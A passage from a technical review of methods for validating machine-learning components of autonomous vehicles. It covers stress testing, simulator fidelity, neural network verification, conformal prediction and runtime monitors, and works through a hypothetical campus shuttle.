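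Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planning software of a commercial truck, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front. Random sensor errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs but tended to repeat one pattern of errors. Another method, which repeatedly retrains a generative network on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were more varied and far more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Only the random runs can be used to estimate the failure rate. By the 3/*p* rule, they limit it to about 1 in 670 for this scenario, under the sensor errors that Warner and colleagues assumed.

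Importance sampling can estimate how often failures occur as well as find them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to cause a crash, then weighted each crash by how likely the moves were in normal traffic. Most moments of driving provide no information about crashes, so they trained the vehicles only on the critical ones. On a simulated two-lane highway, crashes rose from about 1.6 per 10 million drives to 3.2 per 1,000.

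They measured the speed-up by counting the drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. In ordinary traffic, that precision requires observing about 30 crashes.

| Test | Drives needed in ordinary traffic | Drives needed in accelerated test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
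| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The simulated highway result is the most convincing, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary drives in that simulation, and the crash rate matched the weighted rate from the accelerated runs. The results in the last two rows have no such check, because it would take 20 million laps of a real track. Their 30% margin comes only from the accelerated runs, so it would not reveal a kind of crash those runs had missed. This is a real danger, since one of the training methods the team tried produced traffic that underestimated the crash rate. The tests also varied only the traffic and the roads, not the weather or the light.

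*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. From about 3,500 laps, it estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. It also found that the car could get stuck at a roundabout when another vehicle edged into its path at a particular position, which the developers fixed. But a system with that crash rate would crash about once every 330 miles in ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence that the method works for a system as safe as a human driver.

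To check that their traffic was realistic, Liu and colleagues compared the crash rate among simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate from Michigan crash statistics, 3.00 per million miles. This agreement is at least partly built in, because the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes scaling the probabilities of human errors to bring simulated crashes into line with crash data.

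They also gave the driving system the true positions of other road users instead of simulated camera images. Testing a shuttle this way would not show whether it can detect someone in a dark coat, because its detector would not be running. The estimated rate would include only failures of the software that decides when to brake.

### Simulated and physical failures

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella measured how failures differ between a small physical car and its simulated copy. Three kinds of steering network each drove single laps while the researchers altered the camera images, 642 laps in all. The totals below combine the three networks:

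| Change to the camera images | Laps in each setting | Failed in simulation | Failed on the physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All of the above | 285 | 197 | 206 |
| Patterns designed to fool the network | 36 | 32 | 22 |

The overall failure rates for ordinary image changes were close, at 69% and 72%, but only because opposite differences partly cancelled out. Changes in light caused far more failures on the physical track than in simulation, and lower resolution caused fewer. The failures also differed in severity, with the car leaving the track without recovering in 152 simulated laps and 191 physical ones.

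Not all of this is due to the simulator, because the researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real images. Each lap therefore compared two networks as well as two settings. The shuttle team would run the same detector in both settings.

Even when a network's steering is similar in both settings, the vehicle may not follow the same path. The physical car drove less smoothly than the simulated one, which the researchers suggest was partly because real motors take time to respond. If the shuttle's simulator leaves out a tenth of a second of brake delay, the real shuttle travels 56 centimetres further than the simulated one when braking from 20 km/h. A stop 1.3 metres from someone in simulation would then be a braking failure on the road.

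Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways, including simulation, to reduce the distance a manufacturer must drive to validate a system, and concluded that none can fully replace tests on real roads. They consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate for manufacturers to rely entirely on simulation.

### Runs that differ on repetition

The same simulated encounter can also end differently from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues ran every case in one of their tests three times and counted the case as failed if any run ended in a collision. Their percentages imply 7 collisions in 273 runs of an unprotected left turn. Since 7 is not a multiple of 3, at least one case must have ended in a collision in only some of its runs. The same reasoning applies to two more of the eight manoeuvres that Autoware.Universe failed.

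If the shuttle fails in 10% of repetitions of an encounter, there is only a 27% chance of seeing a failure in three runs. This matters most when the team is checking whether a repair worked, because one good run after the repair may be luck. The team should repeat the encounter many times with both the old and the new software.

A team estimating a failure rate usually learns more by running many different encounters once each than by using the same number of runs to repeat fewer encounters. Random outcomes average out across the encounters, but the randomness has to resemble what happens on the road. If results change because a busy computer delivers camera images late, the estimate partly reflects the team's own computers. The team could detect this by running a few encounters a hundred times each on a busy machine and again on an idle one.

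### Combining cheap and accurate simulators

A fast simulator might give the driving software the true positions of other road users and use a simple formula for the vehicle's motion. A slower, more accurate one generates sensor data and models the vehicle's physics in detail. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The two gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another.

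Most of that agreement was on scenarios that both vehicles passed. Only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten, produced a failure in both simulators. For each driving system, the less accurate simulator reproduced at most a quarter of the more accurate one's failures. Sorokin and colleagues report that it missed failures more often than it produced false ones, although their precision and recall figures imply the opposite.

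Their method uses the disagreements to decide which simulator should run each new scenario. A classifier trained on the paired runs predicts whether the simulators will agree, based on details such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. If it predicts agreement with high confidence, the scenario runs on the faster simulator, and otherwise on the accurate one. A search program then varies the most dangerous scenarios, as in the searches described earlier. In the same amount of time, the method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching with the accurate simulator alone, and used that simulator 31% less. The results varied widely between repetitions. In an emergency-braking scenario, six searches with the accurate simulator alone each found between 32 and 150 failures.

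That scenario is close to the shuttle's, since a failure meant coming within a metre of a crossing pedestrian while still moving. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator, 20% failed in the accurate one. That error rate may be acceptable in a search, which only has to find some failures to repair. It would ruin an estimate of the failure rate, even though the search had deliberately made these scenarios harder than real encounters. The study also treated the accurate simulator as correct and included no physical tests, so it does not show how many of the failures would happen on a road.

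### Comparing simulated and road failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a check they call risk-estimation fidelity. Testers estimate the failure rate from road tests, *θ̂ʳ*, and from comparable simulated scenarios, *θ̂ˢ*. The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α

where *ε* is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − *α* is the required confidence. Their example uses invented numbers and counts near-misses as failures. The estimates must agree to within 2 percentage points with a probability above 0.95.

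On the road, there are 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios (3.4%), and the simulator produces 45 in 2,000 (2.25%), a difference of −1.15 percentage points. Each estimate has a variance of *θ̂*(1 − *θ̂*)/*n*, and the square root of the summed variances gives a standard error of 0.88 points for the difference. Under a normal distribution with this mean and standard error, the probability of a value between −2 and 2 points is 0.83, so the simulator fails the check.

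| Simulated near-misses | Simulated rate | Probability of agreement within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| 58 in 2,000, after improving the simulator | 2.90% | just over 0.95 |

Running more scenarios helped in the second row mainly because the extra runs happened to include more near-misses. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulation would have raised the probability only to about 0.85. More runs reduce the random error in the simulated rate, but they cannot correct a simulator that makes driving too easy or add to the information from the 500 road scenarios.

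Once the simulator passes the check, Zhao and colleagues run 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, plus or minus about 0.15 percentage points. This margin applies only to the simulated rate. The check allowed the simulator's rate to differ from the road estimate by up to 2 percentage points, more than ten times that margin.

They warn that the check is of little use when failures are too rare to appear in the road sample. If the shuttle fails once in 10,000 encounters, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no failures. A simulator in which the brakes never fail would also show none, and the formula would give a probability of agreement of 1. The 2-point tolerance is also far too loose, since it equals 200 failures per 10,000 encounters. Even with a perfect simulator, the team would need about 150,000 road encounters to check agreement to within 0.5 per 10,000, which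 is five times as many as the shortest test of the shuttle itself.

Near-misses are common enough to compare, but they may not predict failures equally well in simulation and in the real world. In the experiment with the small car, 23% of simulated failures were mild and the car recovered, compared with 7% on the physical track. Anyone who used the simulator's ratio of mild to severe failures to estimate severe failures on the track would have badly underestimated them. Zhao and colleagues argue that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and its development, but they leave the mathematics for combining this evidence to future work. They also suggest giving more weight to failures that happen only on the road, which can injure someone, than to failures that happen only in simulation, which waste time.

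The shuttle team could learn more by comparing quantities it can measure in every encounter, such as the distance at which the detector first finds a person and the delay before the brakes act. A few hundred staged encounters with a dummy, each recreated in the simulator, would be enough to reveal large differences between simulation and road. If the detector finds a dummy in a dark coat at 25 metres in simulation but only at 12 metres on the road, the team knows not to trust its simulated results for people in dark coats, even if the shuttle stopped in time in every staged encounter.

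## What proofs and mathematical bounds for the network can add

Road and simulator tests check one input at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Other theorems give an upper bound on how often a network will be wrong. If such results could replace some of the 30,000 encounters in the invented shuttle's test, they would save the team months of work. But each theorem holds only under its own conditions, and most concern single outputs of the detector, not whether the shuttle stops in time.

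### Proving that small changes make no difference

Robustness verification starts from one input *x*, such as a photograph in which the detector finds a person. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, define a classifier *F* as *ε*-locally robust at *x* if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Many studies measure this distance by the largest change to any one colour value. If the values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and may change by up to 2, each can take five levels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so there are 5³⁰⁷² altered copies, far too many to test.

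A verifier calculates the range of outputs a network can produce over a range of inputs. Suppose a tiny network reads one brightness value *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes *a* = max(0, *x* − 0.5) and *b* = max(0, 0.5 − *x*), and reports a person if the score 1 − 4*a* − 4*b* is above 0.5. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 0.1, so the score is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. This bound is too low to prove that the network always reports a person. However, *a* and *b* are never both positive. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5 and treats each half separately, it finds that the score is at least 0.6 in both, which proves that the network reports a person for every *x* in the range. A large network may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

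*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network, VGG16, had 138 million parameters, but it accounted for only 18 problems, and some of those allowed changes to just one pixel. The benchmark for classifying photographs with vision transformers, a type of network common in current image models, used networks with at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark closest to the shuttle's detector used a cut-down object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels.

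Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more errors on ordinary images. The competition report gives results for several networks trained this way:

| Images | Largest change to a colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and provably robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
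| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

By comparison, Dong, Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary network that classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly (*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, 2021).

Another approach is to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly. Suppose the sign of an output *f(x)* decides the answer, and *f* changes by at most *K* times the distance the input moves. The answer then stays the same within a distance of |*f(x)*|/*K*. With an output of 3 and *K* = 2, that distance is 1.5. The usual upper limit on *K* is the product of the limits for the separate layers, so ten layers with a limit of 2 each give *K* = 1,024, and the guaranteed distance for the same output falls to 0.003. Hu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the limit for every layer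 at 1. They obtained guarantees for networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, far larger than any in the competition.

The guarantees still cover only tiny changes. Hu and colleagues measure distance as the square root of the summed squared changes, and 1 is among the larger distances they report. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values changes each value by less than one of 255 brightness steps.

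Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. They listed none for second-placed Vibecheck, which two developers had built in two months with an AI coding tool. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold on the shuttle's hardware. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to supply a written proof with each positive result.

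### Wrong answers, new images and natural changes

A robust answer can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of a perfectly robust classifier that answers "dog" to everything. If the shuttle's detector misses a man in a dark coat, a verifier might prove that it also misses him in every slightly altered copy of the photograph.

Each proof also covers only images close to one the team already has. Dong and colleagues report that in real image collections, half the distance between the closest images with different labels is usually three to seven times the distance that robustness studies allow. The proofs therefore leave out most of the space between known images, which is where almost all new photographs will fall.

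Natural changes are usually too large as well. When a camera moves slightly, the edge of a dark coat shifts onto pixels that used to show a pale wall, and the values of those pixels may change by 100 or more. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers camera movement, but only shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the shuttle moves 18.5 centimetres between images at 20 km/h.

One way around this is to attach an image generator to the network and verify the two together. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator draws a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and a network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can then cover a range of distances and surroundings with only those five inputs. But the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can draw, so if a generator used for pictures of people never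 draws anyone crouching, the proof doesn't cover crouching people.

Proofs are much more useful when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark, consists of 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft, so engineers can state what it must do over whole ranges of flight conditions. If the shuttle used a small network to decide when to brake, the team could try to prove that it always brakes when the detector reports a person within 9 metres. The team could not specify the detector itself this way, because no similar formula describes every image that contains a person.

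### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a similar guarantee for networks that are too large for a verifier. The team adds random noise to an image many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This procedure amounts to a new, "smoothed" detector. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, that answer stays the same within a distance of

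R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The guarantee works because moving the original image a short way barely changes the range of noisy copies it produces.

The team has to estimate *p* from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the team can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993. With *σ* = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is then 1.23. Getting the same answer for all of 100,000 copies would raise the distance only to 1.9.

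The 99.9% confidence covers only errors from the random sampling of noise and is not the probability that the shuttle brakes. If the team certified 30,000 images this way, it could expect up to 30 false certificates. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector, so the shuttle would have to use that instead of the original. With 1,000 noisy copies per image and 30 images per second, this would mean running the original detector on 30,000 copies a second.

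Noise also makes images harder to recognise. Developers can place a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise, but *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that one popular kind estimates the amount of noise incorrectly, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier to handle this difference improved the results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra rounds of noise removal can lower accuracy on ordinary images, because each round adds some randomness. Even when smoothing works well, it covers only the same small changes to known images as a proof does.

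### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits a network's error rate on new data to its error rate on the training data plus a margin, and holds with a stated probability over the choice of training data. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out that if each input counts as a demand, the error rate weighted by the operational profile equals the probability of failure per demand.

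They divide this error rate into three parts. Some error comes from training that did not find the best weights, and some from an architecture that cannot represent the best possible classifier. The rest is inherent in the task, for example when a shape in fog could be a person or a post and labellers disagree. Better training or a better architecture can reduce only the first two.

The classical margin, as *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives it, is of the order of

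√(h · log(n) / n)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *h* is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of this design could fit under every possible labelling. Suppose *h* is 1 million and the team has 1 million images. Ignoring constant factors, the margin is √13.8, or about 3.7. The bound then limits the error rate to 370%, which is true of any network. Reducing the margin to 1 in 10,000 would take about 3.6 quadrillion images.

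The margin is so large because it has to hold for every network of the same design, including those that memorise their training images and fail on everything else. Testing one finished network on new data only has to cover that network, so about 30,000 failure-free trials can support the same limit. The bound also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is no longer true if a team collects extra night images for training.

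Newer bounds can be much tighter. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses sample compression, in which the bound is tighter when fewer of the training examples are enough to produce the final result. The paper reports guarantees close to the system's actual behaviour. The team does not need to know the distribution of the data, but the examples still have to come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

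### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled cases, separate from the training data, to choose a threshold with a known error rate. For the shuttle, each case could be one encounter with a person. Its score could be 1 minus the detector's highest confidence in that person before the shuttle must brake, so a high score means the detector nearly missed them.

Let the scores in *n* calibration encounters be *s₁ … sₙ*, and let the next encounter's score be *sₙ₊₁*. The method assumes that the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. The chance that it is no higher than the *k*-th smallest calibration score is therefore

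P(sₙ₊₁ ≤ s₍ₖ₎) = k / (n + 1)

To limit the error rate to *α*, the team needs *k*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − *α*, so it chooses

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Since there are only *n* calibration scores, *k* cannot exceed *n*. This requires *n*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − *α*, or *n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration encounters. With fewer, the only safe threshold is one that accepts everything, and the shuttle would brake all the time.

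With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the lowest confidence that the detector gave any person. If it gave someone in a dark coat a confidence of 0.002, the shuttle would have to brake for anything that scores at least 0.002, including many shadows. The theorem would still hold, but the shuttle would probably exceed its limit on needless braking.

The 1 in 10,000 miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that people often mistakenly apply such averages to one particular prediction. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows how far the result from a single set can fall short of the average. With 9,999 encounters, a third as many as in the failure-free test, and the highest score as the threshold, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds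 *p* is (1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹⁹. For *p* = 0.0001, this is 37%. To reduce it to 5%, the team needs 29,956 encounters, the same number as in the failure-free test.

The guarantee is also an average over people and conditions. If 10% of encounters happen at night, the detector could miss 10 of every 10,000 people at night and nobody by day, and still meet the guarantee. The team could calibrate separately for each group, but would need at least 9,999 encounters from each.

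Exchangeability is easy to break. Calibrating in summer and operating in winter breaks it, and *CLEAR* (2025) found that even a realistic split of one dataset into earlier and later cases does too. Successive camera images are also not exchangeable with images from other encounters. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) handles this by treating a whole run of a control system as one case, with a score that covers every moment of the run. The calibration runs must come from the same system operating in the same way, so a change to the shuttle's braking software could require new runs.

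### Adding up error rates over small cells

Dong, Zhao and colleagues combine robustness with the operational profile. Their method divides all possible inputs into *m* small cells, estimates the error rate *λᵢ* in each, and weights it by *Opᵢ*, the probability that an input in real use falls in that cell:

λ = Σ (from i = 1 to m) Opᵢ · λᵢ

The formula resembles stratified sampling, but the cells are far smaller than groups such as day and night, because every input in a cell must have the same correct label. The label from one known input can then be used for the whole cell. The researchers estimate *Opᵢ* by fitting a smooth distribution to data from real use, and *λᵢ* by drawing random inputs within the cell and counting the wrong answers.

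They tried this on three artificial datasets in which each input is a point in a square. For the first, they cut the square into 250 × 250 cells:

| Dataset | Error rate on test points | Average over all cells | Weighted by the operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

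In the main example, weighting raises the estimate because errors are concentrated where inputs are common. But the weighted estimates are all below the error rates on test points, in one case by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because if the test points represent real use, their error rate is itself an estimate of *λ*. A likely cause is that the method labels each cell containing no known points with the network's most common answer there. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right.

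The stated precision is also doubtful. For the main example, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. This follows from its formula only if the number it lists as a variance is really a standard deviation. If the number is a variance, the limit is 0.88%.

Images contain too many values for the input space to be divided into cells. Just halving the range of each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values would produce 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore train a network that compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilds it from them. They estimate the operational profile from the compressed versions, then check robustness around a random sample of the rebuilt images. Each check took about 7 seconds for CIFAR-10.

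This makes the calculation possible, but it covers only regions around images the team has already collected. In the researchers' study of a simulated underwater vehicle, the rebuilt images kept the main objects but blurred the background, where a distant pedestrian would appear in the shuttle's images. The study also found that training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle's detector. But for a small ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that a loss this large can make a detector less reliable overall.

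Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions, such as independence between the estimates for different cells, are hard to justify. The problems they list as unsolved include learning the operational profile from sparse data and labelling empty cells. The method could show where the shuttle's detector is fragile, but its estimate could not replace the encounter test.

### Whether anyone can provide a provable guarantee

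Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue that existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). Exact verification cannot handle large networks or an unpredictable environment. Testing cannot prove that no faults remain, even when neuron coverage guides it. Engineers can sometimes argue that ordinary software may be free of faults, but they cannot argue this for neural networks, whose failures are too easy to find.

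They propose aiming for a statistical guarantee of the form

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where *err* is the error probability, *ε* is its limit and 1 − *δ* is the required confidence. The shuttle's claim already has this form, with *ε* = 0.0001 and *δ* = 0.05. A failure-free test of the whole shuttle can support it, provided the encounters match real use and the oracle notices every failure. The criticism therefore applies to methods for checking networks, and is too broad if it includes operational testing. What Bensalem and colleagues add is a plan for building the guarantee from evidence about the parts.

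The first step analyses the whole system to establish what it requires of each component. The second analyses the network together with a runtime monitor, which compares each new input with past ones. The monitor groups earlier data into boxes according to the network's internal signals and marks each box as good or bad. It accepts the network's answer in a good box and rejects it in a bad one. The method then needs guaranteed limits on the error rate within each box and on how often the monitor is wrong about whether a new input belongs to the confirmed boxes.

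To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a single box is at most 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 examples without an error. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Bensalem and colleagues suggest, would require about 150 million, because its bound doesn't get tighter when errors are rare. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics for combining the two guarantees to future work.

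Combining components is also difficult because their failures may tend to occur together. For example, rain might make the detector miss people and also lengthen the shuttle's stopping distance. Bensalem and colleagues recommend guarantees for individual inputs in such cases, and an overall error rate for the network only when failures are unrelated. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) agrees that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but warns that they can miss rare events and are hard to combine when a system contains both learned and ordinary software.

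In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that methods which calculate bounds could handle up to 10,000 hidden neurons. That part of their argument has since weakened, because the billion-parameter networks in *LipNeXt* show that size alone no longer rules out a proof. Those networks need a special design, however, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still called verification an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One tool in that competition could use conformal prediction for larger networks, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

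*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) objects that a guarantee with both an error limit and a confidence level permits rare but critical violations even when it holds, and calls for methods that remove the error limit. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* argues that a proof restricted to a defined operating domain is not necessarily weaker than a statistical estimate, because the estimate holds only for the distribution of its data. This is a good argument for a controller whose inputs are distances and speeds, since engineers can define the domain exactly, but it helps much less with a camera, where they would first have to define mathematically which images contain a person.

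## Supervising the component in operation

Suppose that after testing and repair, the hypothetical shuttle's detector still makes errors that would cause a braking failure in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, ten times the limit. The team could add a runtime monitor, which checks the detector during operation and starts a safe response, or fallback, when the detector seems unreliable. If the monitor misses 10% of the dangerous errors, the shuttle fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, which is the limit. If it misses 40% of the dangerous errors that occur on the campus, the shuttle fails in 4 of 10,000 encounters.

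### Choosing a fallback

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes three kinds of fallback: stopping, switching to a backup component, and continuing more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. A fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. If the shuttle used the same detector to pull over to the kerb, it could hit the person the detector had just failed to detect.

The fallback must also start early enough to keep the system safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) summarises the Simplex architecture, in which designers work out the region of states from which a simple, carefully checked controller can always keep the system safe. That controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of that region. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

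At 20 km/h, the shuttle needs an alarm at least 9 metres from a person to stop a metre short, so an alarm at 6 metres comes too late. At 10 km/h it needs only about 3.7 metres, so slowing down in fog gives the monitor more time. Earlier alarms also allow gentler braking. If the alarm comes three seconds before the shuttle would reach someone at 20 km/h, the shuttle is 16.7 metres away and can stop a metre short by slowing at 1.2 m/s².

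Stopping has its own risks. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that in road tests of some automated vehicles, other drivers often hit the vehicles from behind when the vehicles braked hard.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which works like the automatic validity checks for generated test images. Developers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on images from normal driving. If it rebuilds a camera image badly, that image is probably unlike the training data. On the road, SelfOracle calculates the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, then averages this error over several images so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

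To set the threshold, developers fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors from normal driving. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *ε* and calculate

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where *F(e)* is the fitted probability of an error no larger than *e*. Only a share *ε* of normal errors should then exceed the threshold *θ*.

The researchers tested SelfOracle on three simulated steering networks while they varied the light, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With *ε* at 5%, one of the best versions caught 405 of 526 failures (77%). It raised false alarms in 12% of harmless three-second periods in altered conditions and about 5% in normal driving. With *ε* at 1%, it caught 56% of failures, and the false alarm rates fell to 5% in altered conditions and 0.2% in normal driving. At stricter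 thresholds, it caught almost no failures.

A network may process an unfamiliar image correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found that the monitor that best detects unfamiliar inputs is not always the one that best detects the network's errors. The shuttle's detector may handle a newly painted building correctly and still miss a man in a dark coat on a familiar road.

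### Attention maps and uncertainty

Other monitors use information from inside the network. ThirdEye calculates an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most influenced the output, and its best version raises an alarm when the map changes sharply between images. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times with different neurons switched off at random. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and compares their outputs. Steering angles of −8°, 1° and 12° from three networks suggest much more uncertainty than angles of 2°, 2° and 3°.

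Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared these methods on 265 failures of a simulated lane-keeping car. Some failures came from bad weather and others from mutants, which drove in normal sunny conditions. The table averages the results over the different sets of failures:

| Monitor | Failures caught 1 second ahead | Failures caught 3 seconds ahead | Share of alarms that were correct, 3 seconds ahead |
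|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 34% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 88% | 77% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 84% | 89% |

SelfOracle did worst on the mutants, predicting 41% of their failures three seconds ahead, compared with 87% for the ensemble of ten. This makes sense, because the mutants' camera images looked normal and the fault was in the network. The ensemble of ten took less than 5 milliseconds per image, fast enough for a camera that records 30 images a second. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble.

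Ensembles performed best of the four methods for lane keeping in these results, but networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, as they did in the majority votes that Guerriero and colleagues tested.

### Forecasting a safety measure

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast a safety measure, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Their monitor uses the measure's recent values, the network's recent outputs and the driving conditions to predict a range of values for the next three seconds. It raises an alarm if a chosen value in that range breaks the safety limit.

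In the driving experiment, an alarm based on the middle of the range caught 63% of violations, and 88% of its alarms were correct. A second alarm was based on a near-worst case, which the true value was predicted to exceed only 5 times in 1,000. It caught 98.5% of violations, but only about 60% of its alarms were correct. The test set was small, with roughly 150 violations.

This works for lane keeping because another sensor, such as GPS, can measure the car's position. The shuttle's safety measure is its distance from a person, and if that distance comes from the detector, the forecaster has no distance to use when the detector misses someone. The same problem affects a newer forecaster that uses the positions and speeds of nearby road users. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used it to find near misses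 in simulation and reran them with small changes. This exposed 38% more failures than using SelfOracle to choose what to rerun. The simulator supplied the positions, so the result applies to finding failures before release, not to supervising a vehicle on the road.

### Written rules and simple sensors

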